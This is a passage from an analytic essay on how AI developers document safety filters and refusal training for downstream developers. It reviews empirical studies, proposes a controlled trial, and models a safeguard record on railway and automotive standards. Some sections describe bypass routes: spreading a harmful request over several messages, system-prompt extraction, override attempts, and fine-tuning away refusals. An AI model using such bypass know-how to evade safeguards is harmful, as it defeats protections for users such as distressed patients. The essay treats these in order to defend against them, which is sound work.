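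Sun and colleagues built a tool that gathers such fragments and summarises them with a language model. It found 93.2% of the sentences containing reasons, but about half of the sentences it picked out did not contain reasons. Twelve Java programmers said the summaries helped them understand unfamiliar changes, but the study did not test whether they then made better changes. People often find an explanation satisfying without acting differently because of it, so the programmers' opinions are much weaker evidence than a count of correct decisions.

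### Advice at the moment of the mistake

Developers see these documents only if they open them, but a warning can appear while they are working. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, built security advice into an encryption library. Programmers often use such libraries in ways that work but are insecure. When a programmer made an unsafe choice, such as a weak encryption algorithm or too short a key, the library reported the problem and offered guidance on a secure alternative. In an online experiment with 53 participants, 73% of those who received the advice fixed their insecure code.

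This is encouraging because the study measured the security of the code, not opinions about a document. But 73% is the share of warned programmers who made the repair, not the improvement over programmers who had no warning, some of whom may correct their own mistakes. The advice also combined an interruption, an explanation of the problem and a way to fix it, and a programmer could paste in the fix without reading the explanation. To find out how much the explanation contributes, an experimenter would need to compare the full message with one containing only "insecure, use this instead".

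Gorski and colleagues' participants also had a different incentive from developers who inherit safeguards. They had just made a mistake, and fixing it let them finish their task. A developer who removes an inherited filter usually wants something, such as speed or fewer false refusals, and would have to give it up to heed a warning. I would not expect the same 73% there.

Two years later, Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Listen to Developers!* that existing prototypes of such warnings copied the design of warnings for ordinary computer users. They asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what information would help them avoid insecure code, and the developers proposed five core elements for a message. Focus groups can show what developers want to see, but they can't establish whether a message designed that way would change more code.

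### Commit messages and defects

Programmers have written millions of commit messages, which let researchers study written reasons outside the laboratory. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) summarise two earlier findings in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. Imtiaz and colleagues found that about 44% of messages leave out either what changed or why. Li and colleagues found that changes whose messages lack a reason are more likely to be associated with defects, and that reviewers are less likely to accept them.

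Writing down the reason for a change may prevent defects in two ways. Explaining the change could expose a flaw in the programmer's thinking, and the explanation could stop a later programmer from undoing something important. But well-explained changes might also have fewer defects without the explanations being the cause. A rushed programmer tends to write both worse messages and worse code, and a difficult, confused change is both harder to explain and more likely to fail. If that accounts for the whole difference, making people fill in a "why" field would produce more text without improving the code. Only an experiment that required reasons for randomly chosen changes, and not for others, could distinguish these explanations.

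Rabbi and colleagues' own results give a further reason for caution. They studied 675 security-related changes that AI coding agents proposed to open-source projects, and found that message quality had only a limited effect on whether the project accepted the change. This may be because an AI agent can write a fluent message for any change, so fluency is a poor sign of care. If so, the link among human programmers existed partly because a good message was a sign of a careful author.

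### Richer risk reports for AI models

The experiments with AI models concern which model developers choose, and stop before anyone changes a safeguard. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, began by asking what developers want from the risk section of a model card. They reviewed eight papers and interviewed 16 AI developers over five rounds, redesigning a sample card after each. They ended with five requirements:

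- It covers different types of risk that are specific to the model.
- It presents them in a clear structure.
- It connects them to real uses.
- It offers safeguards that the reader can act on.
- It puts the most important risks first.

Developers asked for concrete uses in particular. One complained that a card described its model as suitable for "sequence classification", a technical category, and wanted to see real applications.

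RiskRAG is a program that drafts a report to meet these requirements. It looks up the model cards of similar models and news of incidents involving similar systems, then uses the language model GPT-4o to turn what it finds into a list of risks with matching safeguards. The report compiles what people have written about comparable models rather than giving an upstream developer's account of why a particular safeguard exists. It can also be wrong, and one report listed misleading images as a risk of a model that could not create images.

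In the first of two user studies, 50 developers each had to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They rated the risk sections of an ordinary model card and a RiskRAG report on a five-point scale. RiskRAG scored higher than the card for offering clear ways to reduce risk (4.08 against 3.08) and for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40). It did not score significantly higher for being easy to understand or relevant to the task. Overall, 74% of the developers preferred RiskRAG.

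In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for a job such as transcribing speech for broadcast subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions. Then they read about a real incident, such as a transcription model that had invented violent language, along with risk information about both models, and could change their minds. Each person did this twice with different pairs of models, once with the original model cards and once with RiskRAG reports.

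With RiskRAG, developers named more risks and proposed more safeguards when explaining their final choice, and both differences were statistically significant. Three of the researchers scored the explanations, so the scores could be biased unless the scorers didn't know which report each person had read. Even with perfect scoring, a report that lists more risks and safeguards gives its readers more to repeat. The result shows that developers took in the material and could use it in an argument, but not that they would install the safeguards they named.

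The figures for changed decisions are weaker. Of 38 developers, 31 (82%) switched models with RiskRAG and 29 (76%) with the ordinary cards. Rao and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference, and a difference of two people is far too small to support a claim. They also deliberately chose pairs of models with no right answer, so a switch was not an improvement. It may be more surprising that about three-quarters of developers switched after reading an incident and an ordinary risk section, although being invited to reconsider probably encouraged some of them.

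Developers became significantly less confident in their choice after reading a risk report of either kind. Rao and colleagues also say that confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with the ordinary cards, and they take this as a sign of more careful thinking, but their analysis does not support the comparison. The interaction term, which tests whether the drop differed between the two formats, was not significant for developers (F(1,37) = 0.59, p ≈ 0.45), designers or media professionals.

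### Whether anyone would read them

The usual objection to mandated disclosures is that nobody reads them. People accept a website's terms and conditions without opening them, and requiring longer or clearer terms changes little. If developers don't read safeguard documentation either, its quality hardly matters. The experiments above don't show whether developers would read it unprompted, because the experimenters handed people the documents or interrupted them with a warning.

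One could reply that developers are a more expert audience than shoppers. They understand the vocabulary, can act on what they learn, and often look for reasons without being told to. The designers in Karsenty's study asked why earlier decisions had been made, and Sun and colleagues cite several studies in which programmers regularly tried to find out why someone had changed a piece of code. Someone with a specific question is much more motivated to read than someone who wants to get past a pop-up.

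I find only half of this reply convincing, since people with the expertise to use a document may still not open it. Most of the developers Rao and colleagues interviewed had worked with AI for four years or more, yet they said they usually concentrate on the technical parts of a model's documentation and often overlook the sections on risk. One predicted that few people would read a whole section of text on the subject. In the later study, two developers suspected that the vague wording of ordinary cards was meant to hide something, so poor documentation may even lead readers to make a habit of skipping it.

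Both sides could be right about different documents. Developers may ignore a general chapter on risks when choosing a model, but read two sentences beside a setting they are about to change. The Debian maintainer, for example, read the comment next to the line. A test of whether written reasons work therefore has to leave developers free to skip them.

### The missing trial

A direct test would give developers an application with a safeguard and an incentive to remove it, and vary only whether they can see the reason for the safeguard. The filter on a reasoning model's chain of thought would suit this test. Suppose each participant takes over a homework helper for children, built on gpt-oss-120b, and has a few hours to halve its response time. The slowest step is a filter that summarises the chain of thought before it reaches the screen. Participants could meet the target by deleting the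 filter and displaying the raw text. They could also meet it by hiding the chain of thought completely, which takes a little more work but still protects the children.

The organisers would randomly assign participants to two groups. Both would get the same code, with a note beside the filter that describes what it does and includes a request not to remove it. For one group, the note would also give OpenAI's reasons for filtering the chain of thought and list the filter's known failures. For the other group, it would instead include an equally long description of how the filter's code works, so that a longer, more noticeable comment could not alone explain any difference between the groups.

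The main outcome would be whether the protection still worked in the program each participant handed in. The organisers should test this by running the program with prompts that produce unsuitable reasoning, because asking participants whether they kept the safeguard would miss those who broke it by accident. They should also log who opened the note, but still compare the full groups, because comparing only those who opened it would mix up the effect of the reason with the carefulness of people who read notes.

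High retention can also mean that developers avoided a safe change because of a note, as happened with OpenSSL. The trial therefore needs a second version in which the reason no longer applies and deleting the filter is the right decision, such as a tool for researchers who study the model's raw reasoning on a closed machine. If the written reasons help developers think, they should raise retention in the homework helper and lower it in the research tool. If they raise it in both, they only make developers cautious, and a warning in capital letters would do the same with less effort.

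The number of participants depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. Assume that 50% of developers would keep the protection without the reason and 65% with it. **These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either one.** The 15-point gain is somewhat smaller than the 22 points by which written reasons improved individual decisions in Falessi and colleagues' experiment. The conventional standards are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the assumed effect if it is real. These standards correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

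n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.50 × 0.50) + (0.65 × 0.35)] ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)²

n per group = 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167

A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 170, so the trial needs about 340 developers for the homework helper. If one in five dropped out, the organisers would have to recruit 425. The research tool would need its own participants, or the same people could do both tasks in random order, though they might then guess the purpose of the second task from the first.

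Detecting smaller effects requires much larger groups. If the reason raised retention only to 60%, each group would need about 385 developers. Unread notes could shrink the effect further. If only a third of developers read the reason, and it raises retention by 15 points among those who do, the average gain is 5 points, and detecting it would take about 1,560 developers per group. An organiser who expects few readers might do better to run a small pilot first to count how many people open the note.

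No experiment described here was large enough to reliably detect the assumed rise from 50% to 65%. A two-group trial with 53 people, as in Gorski and colleagues' study, would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it. The Shostack + Friends Blog quotes the abstract of a controlled experiment on encryption libraries that recruited 256 Python developers from GitHub. A two-group trial of that size would have about a 69% chance. Finding people who have deployed or fine-tuned an open-weight model would be harder than finding Python programmers. Designing a controlled experiment and its materials can also take up to 3,000 hours, Falessi and colleagues estimate.

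## How to write the record for one safeguard

Until someone runs that trial, the best guide to what a safeguard record should contain is the practice of engineers who already supply safety-related parts to strangers. Railway suppliers, car-component makers and software teams all have ways of passing on conditions and reasons. These are conventions rather than experimental findings, but they deal with a problem AI developers share, which is that builders often don't know where their parts will be used.

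### A filter that looks broken

Suppose a laboratory releases an open-weight health assistant together with a filter for dangerous medical advice. (The example and all its figures are invented.) The filter is a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. It scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely an answer is to be dangerous, and blocks any that score 0.50 or more. A company downloads both and builds an app with them.

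Out of every 100,000 requests to the app, 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 99,900. It therefore stops 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its blocks are correct. To a developer who reads the blocked requests, the filter will appear to be wrong nearly every time, and with users complaining, the developer may well switch it off.

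Harmful requests are so rare here that even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than catches, so the false alarms don't mean the filter is broken. The Frontier Model Forum notes that detection systems that catch most harmful requests often block harmless ones too, and that developers can adjust the threshold to suit their tolerance for risk. If the company raised the threshold to 0.80, the filter would block only higher-scoring requests. It would catch 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly block 0.5% of the rest.

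| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 0 | 0 | None |
| Threshold 0.50 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Threshold 0.80 | 80 | About 500 | 14% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the filter catches eight-ninths as many harmful requests as it does at 0.50, with a quarter of the false alarms. It blocks about six harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 stops ten more harmful requests but blocks about 1,500 more harmless ones, or 150 for each extra catch. Some companies would accept that tradeoff, since a wrong block might delay a user by a minute, while a wrong answer might lead to a death. A developer who knows only that the filter can be turned on or off can't make this comparison.

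A developer who found the threshold in the code would still struggle to work out what raising it would do. They could easily count how many fewer requests the filter blocked, but not how many harmful ones it now let through. If one request in a thousand were harmful, they would have to read about 500,000 requests to collect 500 harmful examples. The laboratory has already done that work and could share its test results in two lines of the record.

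### What suppliers in other fields hand over

A railway supplier may sell the same signalling component to many railways. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch edition of the European standard EN 50129, requires suppliers to list the "safety-related application conditions" that must hold for the component to be safe wherever it is used. Each condition must have an identifier, a named type of recipient (such as an application engineer or a maintainer), and a link to at least one hazard that breaking the condition would make possible or much more likely. If the supplier can't name such a hazard, either it isn't a real condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. Recipients must be able to understand each condition without consulting other documents.

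The standard also requires whoever builds the component into a larger system to either close each condition, by providing evidence that they have met it, or pass it on to the next user. This would suit AI models, which pass through long chains of organizations. For example, a hosting company that can't control who uses the health assistant would pass the condition about users to the application developer instead of letting it lapse.

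NEN also warns that suppliers pad these lists with product information, conditions that a better design would have made unnecessary, and conditions that nobody could reasonably apply. Recipients sometimes believe they have applied a condition when they haven't. More generic products usually need more conditions, because the supplier knows less about how people will use them. An open-weight model is about as generic as a product can be, so its developer will be tempted to write a very long list. A new edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), replaces the 2018 text, and national standards bodies have until May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. Its foreword lists no significant changes to application conditions.

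Car makers buy many components that suppliers designed without a particular car in mind. The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, explains how to handle one. The supplier guesses what the car will require, designs for that, and lists the guesses in a safety manual as "assumptions of use". The integrator, meaning the company that builds the component into a car, must check that the supplier's assumed requirements match the real ones and that every assumption holds. If not, it must add safety measures or conclude that the component is unsuitable. It must also justify any departure from the manual's instructions.

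The chip maker Microchip gives more specific instructions in one of its safety manuals. An integrator who can't meet an assumption must show that an alternative works about as well, or that the assumption is irrelevant, perhaps because the application doesn't use that part of the chip. If neither is possible, the integrator must estimate how much the failure rate rises. If the integrator does none of these, Microchip's failure analysis is no longer valid for that product.

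ISO 26262 mainly concerns parts that malfunction, whereas an AI filter usually fails while working as designed. ISO 21448, a companion standard for cars, covers this second kind of failure. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to a program that plans a vehicle's path. The supplier documents the component's functional insufficiencies (weaknesses in what it can do), the conditions that trigger them, and the assumptions about how the component will be used. The car maker then checks those assumptions against the whole vehicle's functions. For the medical filter, an insufficiency would be that it reads one message at a time, and the trigger would be a user who spreads a request over several messages.

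Software teams have a lighter practice, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard set out the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a short text file, stored with the code, that gives a decision's title, context, status and consequences, including the bad ones. Without the record, a newcomer who doesn't understand a past decision can only accept or change it blindly. A team can still reverse the decision, but it is supposed to write a new record and keep the old one, marked as superseded. There is little evidence that this works. When Nygard wrote, six to ten developers had worked on projects with such records over a few months, and all of them said they appreciated the context, but that doesn't show that they made better changes.

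The stricter obligations in railways and cars also depend on someone being able to refuse the product. Under EN 50129, a railway does not accept a signalling system until the supplier has submitted its safety evidence and an independent assessor's report. ISO 26262 isn't a law, but ZVEI says most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance with it. Someone who downloads a model from a public site usually hasn't dealt with an assessor or customer of this kind, so an AI developer who copies the railway form can't count on the recipient to complete their part of it.

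### Filling in the fields

The record below borrows from all three practices. The weak entries resemble text that developers could easily write in good faith.

| Field | Weak entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| What it is and where it sits | "Safety filter." | "Medical request filter, version 2.1. A separate classifier in the folder `request_filter`. It is not part of the model's weights." |
| Harm and threat model | "Prevents misuse." | "Stops requests for advice that could lead someone to overdose or abandon essential treatment. We expect distressed or misinformed adults asking ordinary questions. We did not design it to withstand determined attackers." |
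| How it works | "Uses advanced AI to detect unsafe content." | "Scores each user message from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.50 or above. You can change the threshold in `config.yaml`." |
| Alternatives rejected | "This was the best approach." | "A keyword list blocked most questions about common painkillers. Stronger refusal training made the model decline routine dosing questions." |
| Test results | "98% accurate." | "At 0.50: caught 450 of 500 harmful requests and blocked 200 of 10,000 harmless ones. At 0.80: caught 400 and blocked 50." |
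| What it depends on | "Works in all supported configurations." | "English text, single messages, and a prompt format that separates the user's words from the system prompt. The model's own refusals stop some of what the filter misses." |
| Failure modes | "May occasionally make mistakes." | "Misses requests spread over several messages. Blocks some people who have already taken too much and are asking for help." |
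| Cost to users | "Minimal." | "At 0.50, blocks about 2 in 100 harmless requests. At 0.80, about 1 in 200. Adds 0.05 seconds to each reply." |
| When to change or remove it | "Do not remove." | "Consider 0.80 if false blocks drive users away. Remove it only if you have tested a replacement or if all users are verified clinicians." |
| Test to rerun | "Test thoroughly before deployment." | "Run `test_filter.py`. An unchanged filter gives exactly the counts listed above." |
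| Owner and date | "Safety team." | "Medical safety team, at the address in the repository. Written 3 March 2026. Review by March 2027 or with the next version of the filter or model." |

The better entries fit on about a page. Nygard recommended one or two pages, arguing that nobody reads or updates large documents. *Architecture Decision Record*, on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, advises a single page with links to any supporting material. Developers in a hurry might read only the entry about changes, so it should make sense on its own.

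The first field keeps developers who have downloaded only the weights from assuming that they also have the filter. It should also state what the filter covers, because a name like "safety filter" can mislead. Stable Diffusion's users, for example, could wrongly assume that its filter blocked violence.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provides useful prompts for writing the harm and threat model. Each card describes one risk of language models, including who could suffer which kind of harm, what someone would have to do for the harm to occur, and what access and resources they would need. In the medical example, somebody has to act on the answer. A frightened person alone at home is much more likely to do that than a pharmacist checking a figure, so a downstream developer can see that the audience matters. The sentence about determined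 attackers is just as useful, because a developer who expects them will know to look for a stronger safeguard.

The next two fields should contain only what a successor needs to make a change. For this filter, that means the threshold and where to find it, not the classifier's internal structure. Listing the rejected alternatives keeps the successor from repeating a failed experiment. Without that list, a developer annoyed by the filter might replace it with keyword matching, which would be faster and easier to understand, and find out from users that the replacement blocks most questions about painkillers. If the laboratory never tried an alternative, the entry should be "We did not test any".

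Test results need the most care, because a true number can be useless. The claim of 98% accuracy is correct for the app, where the filter makes the right decision on 97,992 of 100,000 requests. But a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time, so by this measure the developer would improve the safeguard by switching it off. The record should give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A downstream developer can then work out what to expect from their own users:

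share of blocks that are correct = (c × h) ÷ [(c × h) + (w × (1 − h))]

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and w is the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks. A crisis service might see one harmful request in a hundred instead of one in a thousand. If c and w stayed the same at each threshold, 31% of the filter's blocks would be correct at the original threshold and 62% at the higher one. Because the share of correct blocks depends so much on how common harmful requests are, the laboratory shouldn't publish the 4% figure alone.

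The raw counts also show how precise the rates are. With 450 of 500 harmful requests caught, the true rate for similar requests probably lies between about 87% and 93%. If the laboratory had tested only ten harmful requests and caught nine, the rate would also have been 90%, but it would have been too imprecise to be of much use.

None of this guarantees that the results will hold in a new product. In comments on draft US government guidance in 2024, the nonprofits CDT and Data & Society urged developers to tell deployers that upstream tests may not apply downstream. They gave the example that a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear might be a reasonable sign of its power to manipulate people in general, but a poor sign of that risk in an app that only sets reminders. The medical filter could have a similar problem if the laboratory wrote its test requests in careful prose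 and the app's users type in fragments.

Developers can use the dependencies to judge when to distrust the results. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, suggests a strict way to write them for vehicle components, pairing each guarantee with the assumptions under which it holds. "Strong" assumptions must hold wherever anyone uses the component, and "weak" ones only where someone wants a particular behaviour. For the medical filter, a strong assumption would be that the prompt format separates the user's words from the system prompt, because otherwise the filter might score the wrong text. A weak assumption would be that the text is in English, which the filter needs for its 90% catch rate but not to run. When an assumption fails, the paper suggests adapting the surrounding system, or modifying or replacing the component.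 A developer with Spanish-speaking users might translate each message into English before filtering it, and would then have to test the translation as well.

A safeguard's dependence on other safeguards is easy to overlook. At the higher threshold, 20 harmful requests per 100,000 reach the model instead of 10, and only the model's own refusals can stop them. Fine-tuning could weaken those refusals without changing the filter. According to CDT and Data & Society, so could some prompting methods, such as including a few worked examples. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards individually to find weak ones, and also in combination, because safeguards that work individually can still fail when combined. The record for the filter should therefore link to the record for the refusal training and include the result of testing them together, if the laboratory has one.

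Failure modes should include both misses and wrong blocks, with the effect of each. ZVEI gives the example of an electronic steering lock. A parked car is still safe if the lock fails to engage, but if the lock engages while the car is moving, the driver can't steer. An engineer can therefore design the lock to stay open whenever there is any doubt. The medical filter has no safe default like this, because letting a harmful request through can hurt someone, and so can blocking a person who has just swallowed too many tablets and wants to know whether to call an ambulance. Listing only the misses would encourage developers to keep making the filter stricter. With both listed, a developer might think of showing an emergency number on every blocked request, which would reduce the harm from wrong blocks at any threshold.

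A safeguard's drawbacks for users partly overlap with other information in the record, but they deserve their own field because they are usually why people want to remove a safeguard. Upstream developers may be reluctant to admit that a safeguard is annoying, but they gain little by hiding it. Downstream developers will hear about it from users anyway, and may trust the rest of the record less if these drawbacks are described as "minimal".

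"Do not remove" is the worst of the weak entries because, like the same order in OpenSSL, it deters safe changes along with dangerous ones. Microchip's three routes are a better model. A company could remove the filter because it has tested another that works about as well, or because the danger doesn't arise, as in a tool for verified clinicians. It could also weaken the filter and estimate the effect. Raising the threshold to 0.80 is an example of the third route, and would let an estimated ten more harmful requests per 100,000 past the filter. The developer who was about to switch the filter off now has a less risky option with an estimated effect, and a note of the decision for whoever takes over the app.

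The last two fields help readers check whether the rest of the record is still accurate. Anyone can run the test with one command to see whether the filter still matches the record. If it now catches 380 of the 500 harmful requests at the original threshold, something has changed, perhaps because a host has compressed the classifier to save memory. NEN requires railway test reports to state the versions of the component, the configuration data and the tools, and the same details belong beside these counts. Readers can use the date to judge how much might have changed since, and they can ask the owner questions. A team address is safer than a person's name because people leave. If the laboratory later makes 0.80 the default, it should write a new record and mark this one as superseded, so that developers who still have the old version can find the reasons for it.

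### How much to tell attackers

A list of what a filter misses can also help people get past it. This risk is greatest for hosted products, because a user of the company's app who can't remove the filter could learn from the record to spread a request over several messages. Someone who has downloaded the health assistant gains nothing from knowing the filter's weaknesses, since they can just delete it.

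How much this helps the user depends on what they could have found out anyway. The filter is public, so an attacker can download it and try thousands of phrasings in private. Its weakness to split requests is also public, since the Frontier Model Forum describes it as a general problem with using language models as classifiers. CDT and Data & Society observe that working jailbreaks for deployed models are generally widely available, and that people without expertise can use them once they are public. This availability suggests that documenting a familiar trick adds little risk. Publishing a new one requires more care, because people who could not have found it themselves would be able to use it.

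But downstream developers can only compensate for weaknesses they know about. The company behind the app could add a check that reads whole conversations, but it has no reason to add one if it believes the filter already handles them. An upstream developer has three main ways to share this information and can use a different one for each field.

| Level | What it can carry | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
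| Full publication | What the safeguard is, the harm it addresses, how it works, rejected alternatives, overall test results, dependencies, wrong blocks, cost to users, conditions for change, the test command, owner and date | Attackers can read it too |
| General description | The kinds of request the safeguard misses, the attackers it can't withstand, and weak results for particular topics | Developers may not be able to reproduce a failure |
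| Restricted access | Working examples of new bypasses, the most sensitive test requests and detailed attack results | Someone has to decide who gets in, and many legitimate developers won't |

For railways, NEN allows suppliers to leave detailed evidence out of the main safety document if they refer to it precisely, explain the approach clearly and show the evidence to the independent assessor. But the application conditions must not refer to anything that their recipients can't open. An AI developer could likewise restrict access to its evidence while giving every downstream developer the instructions. For example, if it wants downstream developers to check whole conversations, it has to tell all of them, even if it shows only a few of them the conversations that got past the safeguard.

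Derczynski and colleagues include sample prompts and the resulting harmful text in their risk cards, but they recommend not identifying the model, because models change quickly and the output would soon be unrepresentative. Leaving out the model presumably also makes the example harder to misuse. A safeguard record is about one particular version of one filter, so it should name that version and, where the danger warrants it, leave out the prompt instead.

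If access to a record is restricted, someone has to decide who can read it. Some developers already vet users. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, and the same checks could control access to a detailed record. But the upstream developer of an open-weight model doesn't know most of the people who build on it. A two-person company with a health app may not hear that the restricted version of the record exists, or may not have the credentials to get it. Restricting the test field does the most harm, because a developer who can't get the test requests can't check the safeguard after changing it.

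The severity of the harm should decide how much to restrict. For the medical filter, the laboratory could reasonably publish all 500 harmful test requests, because most would be questions anyone could think of and the danger lies in the answers. Anyone with the filter could use the requests to find the 50 it misses, but they could also find gaps with their own questions. A filter against biological weapons is harder, because a well-informed test question can reveal which technical step matters. For that filter, the laboratory should publish the rates, describe the gaps in general terms and share the questions only with vetted testers. It could also publish a few crude requests so that everyone else could at least check whether the filter was running.

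## What AI developers disclose and what the law requires

AI developers already publish a lot about their models, and European law now requires many of them to document more. Most of the information that reaches downstream developers describes the model itself, and less of it explains why the safeguards exist. Where the law requires reasons, developers mainly have to give them to regulators.

### What the counts measure

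Almost every popular open-weight model has a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It checked whether each had a card, safety information, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

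| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The cards' contents depended mainly on who wrote them. Chae and colleagues found more safety-related keywords in cards from Meta and Google than in those from Alibaba's Qwen team. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01), so a developer can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card. The survey covers only heavily downloaded models, though, so it can't show whether they are better documented than obscure ones.

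The 75.2% figure is harder to interpret. The paper describes a keyword search but no separate test for a safety "field", so the figure may only mean that 376 cards contained at least one keyword. Many of the keywords are ordinary words. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and both "capabilities" and "availability" count towards information security. A card that mentions "strong multilingual capabilities" would therefore count in both categories, which are the two most common in the survey, with 256 and 288 models. The better threat-model entry for the medical filter, which describes distressed adults and determined attackers, contains none of the keywords and would score zero.

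Even a better list of keywords wouldn't measure whether a model card explains why a safeguard exists. Suppose one card contains the sentence "This model refuses questions about chemical weapons". Another has the same sentence and adds that the developer chose refusal training because an external filter wouldn't come with the downloaded model. Both cards would get the same score, although the second is much more useful to someone deciding whether to fine-tune the model.

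Chae and colleagues report that the safety sections of model cards often rely on broad warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures observed or the kinds of attack that weaken the safeguards. They don't say how many cards have this fault.

The figure for use policies is low partly because of missing links. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would raise the share of models with one from 21.2% to about 40%. A developer who reads only the card still wouldn't learn of the policy. A use policy is also a poor substitute for a rationale. A developer who sees that a policy bans weapons research can guess why the model refuses questions about explosives, but can't learn from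 the policy how well the refusals work or what else was tried.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" in which developers would disclose much more, including which other models influenced the model, how they trained it to behave safely, how it responded to several kinds of misuse, and its known failure modes. This information would fill many of the fields in a safeguard record, but the template has no field for why the developer chose a measure or which alternatives it rejected.

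### Safeguards that nobody mentions

A downstream developer can't make a sensible decision about a safeguard without knowing that it exists. To see which techniques developers report using, Casper and colleagues identified, in October 2025, the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular such model, looking for five kinds of technique particularly relevant to open weights.

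| Technique | Developers that mentioned it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering with it | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The six developers that mentioned their training data did so in very different amounts of detail. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences about it, while IBM wrote a section. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators. Developers briefly mentioned training data for two of these and didn't mention anything else on the list for any of them.

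Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, and they did not judge the quality of what they found. The table also leaves out ordinary refusal training and separate filters, so it isn't a full list of each model's safeguards. Still, if a company doesn't know that the upstream developer filtered a model's training data, it might fine-tune the model on chemistry textbooks and put back what the developer took out, with no reason to test for this. Casper and colleagues add that cards often omit how much data a developer removed, which makes it hard to compare filters.

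The gaps were common among Chinese releases but not unique to them. For Qwen3, Casper and colleagues found a short passage on training data and nothing on the other four techniques. They found none of the five in the reports on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 or EXAONE-Deep, which is from the South Korean company LG. Alibaba has also released a separate safety filter, Qwen3Guard, which the count did not include. DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to the licence for some of its models, according to Chae and colleagues. Someone choosing a Chinese model may therefore find useful safety material outside the main report.

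### What a close reading finds

Three documents show how much developers already record about their safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models and their tests at length. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a short developer guide to two small classifiers that label prompts as benign or malicious. Thinking Machines' post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the company's decision to release Inkling and a smaller version of it. The documents serve different purposes, so their lengths are weak evidence of how careful each company was.

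All three give a purpose. Meta's classifiers are meant to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, makes a model follow instructions its developer never intended. OpenAI explains that it trained gpt-oss to rank instructions because a hosting company may let its customers add their own message to every prompt, and a customer could use that message to get around the model's guardrails. The ranking lets the host set limits in the system message that its customers can't easily override. A host that knows this has a good reason to keep its limits in the system message and not let customers edit it.

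The threat models are most detailed where the companies worried about catastrophic misuse. For its tampering tests, OpenAI played the part of an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, a large computing budget and the ability to collect data on harmful subjects. OpenAI's card has no comparably detailed account of a well-meaning company that accidentally weakens the refusals while fine-tuning on its own data, although such a company is more likely than that attacker to read the card. Meta describes the types of attack its classifiers are designed to detect, but not how skilled or persistent an attacker they can withstand.

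OpenAI is unusually specific about how much worse its gpt-oss models are than o4-mini at following the system message when a user tries to override it. When users tried to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b protected it 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. When users tried to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, o4-mini 92%, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 64%. OpenAI doesn't know why, but developers can still use these figures, for instance by keeping passwords and private business rules out of the system prompt.

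Meta's Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, perhaps 400 words of English, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them all. A developer who missed this advice might scan only the beginning of a long document. The page refers readers to a fuller card on GitHub for technical information, but doesn't itself give rates for missed attacks or false alarms. Without them, a developer couldn't estimate how many of the classifier's blocks would be correct.

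Thinking Machines doesn't treat refusals as a lasting protection for open weights. It trained versions of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. This result supports the decision to publish the weights, but it doesn't show that an Inkling model without refusals is harmless, because the comparison is only with other open models.

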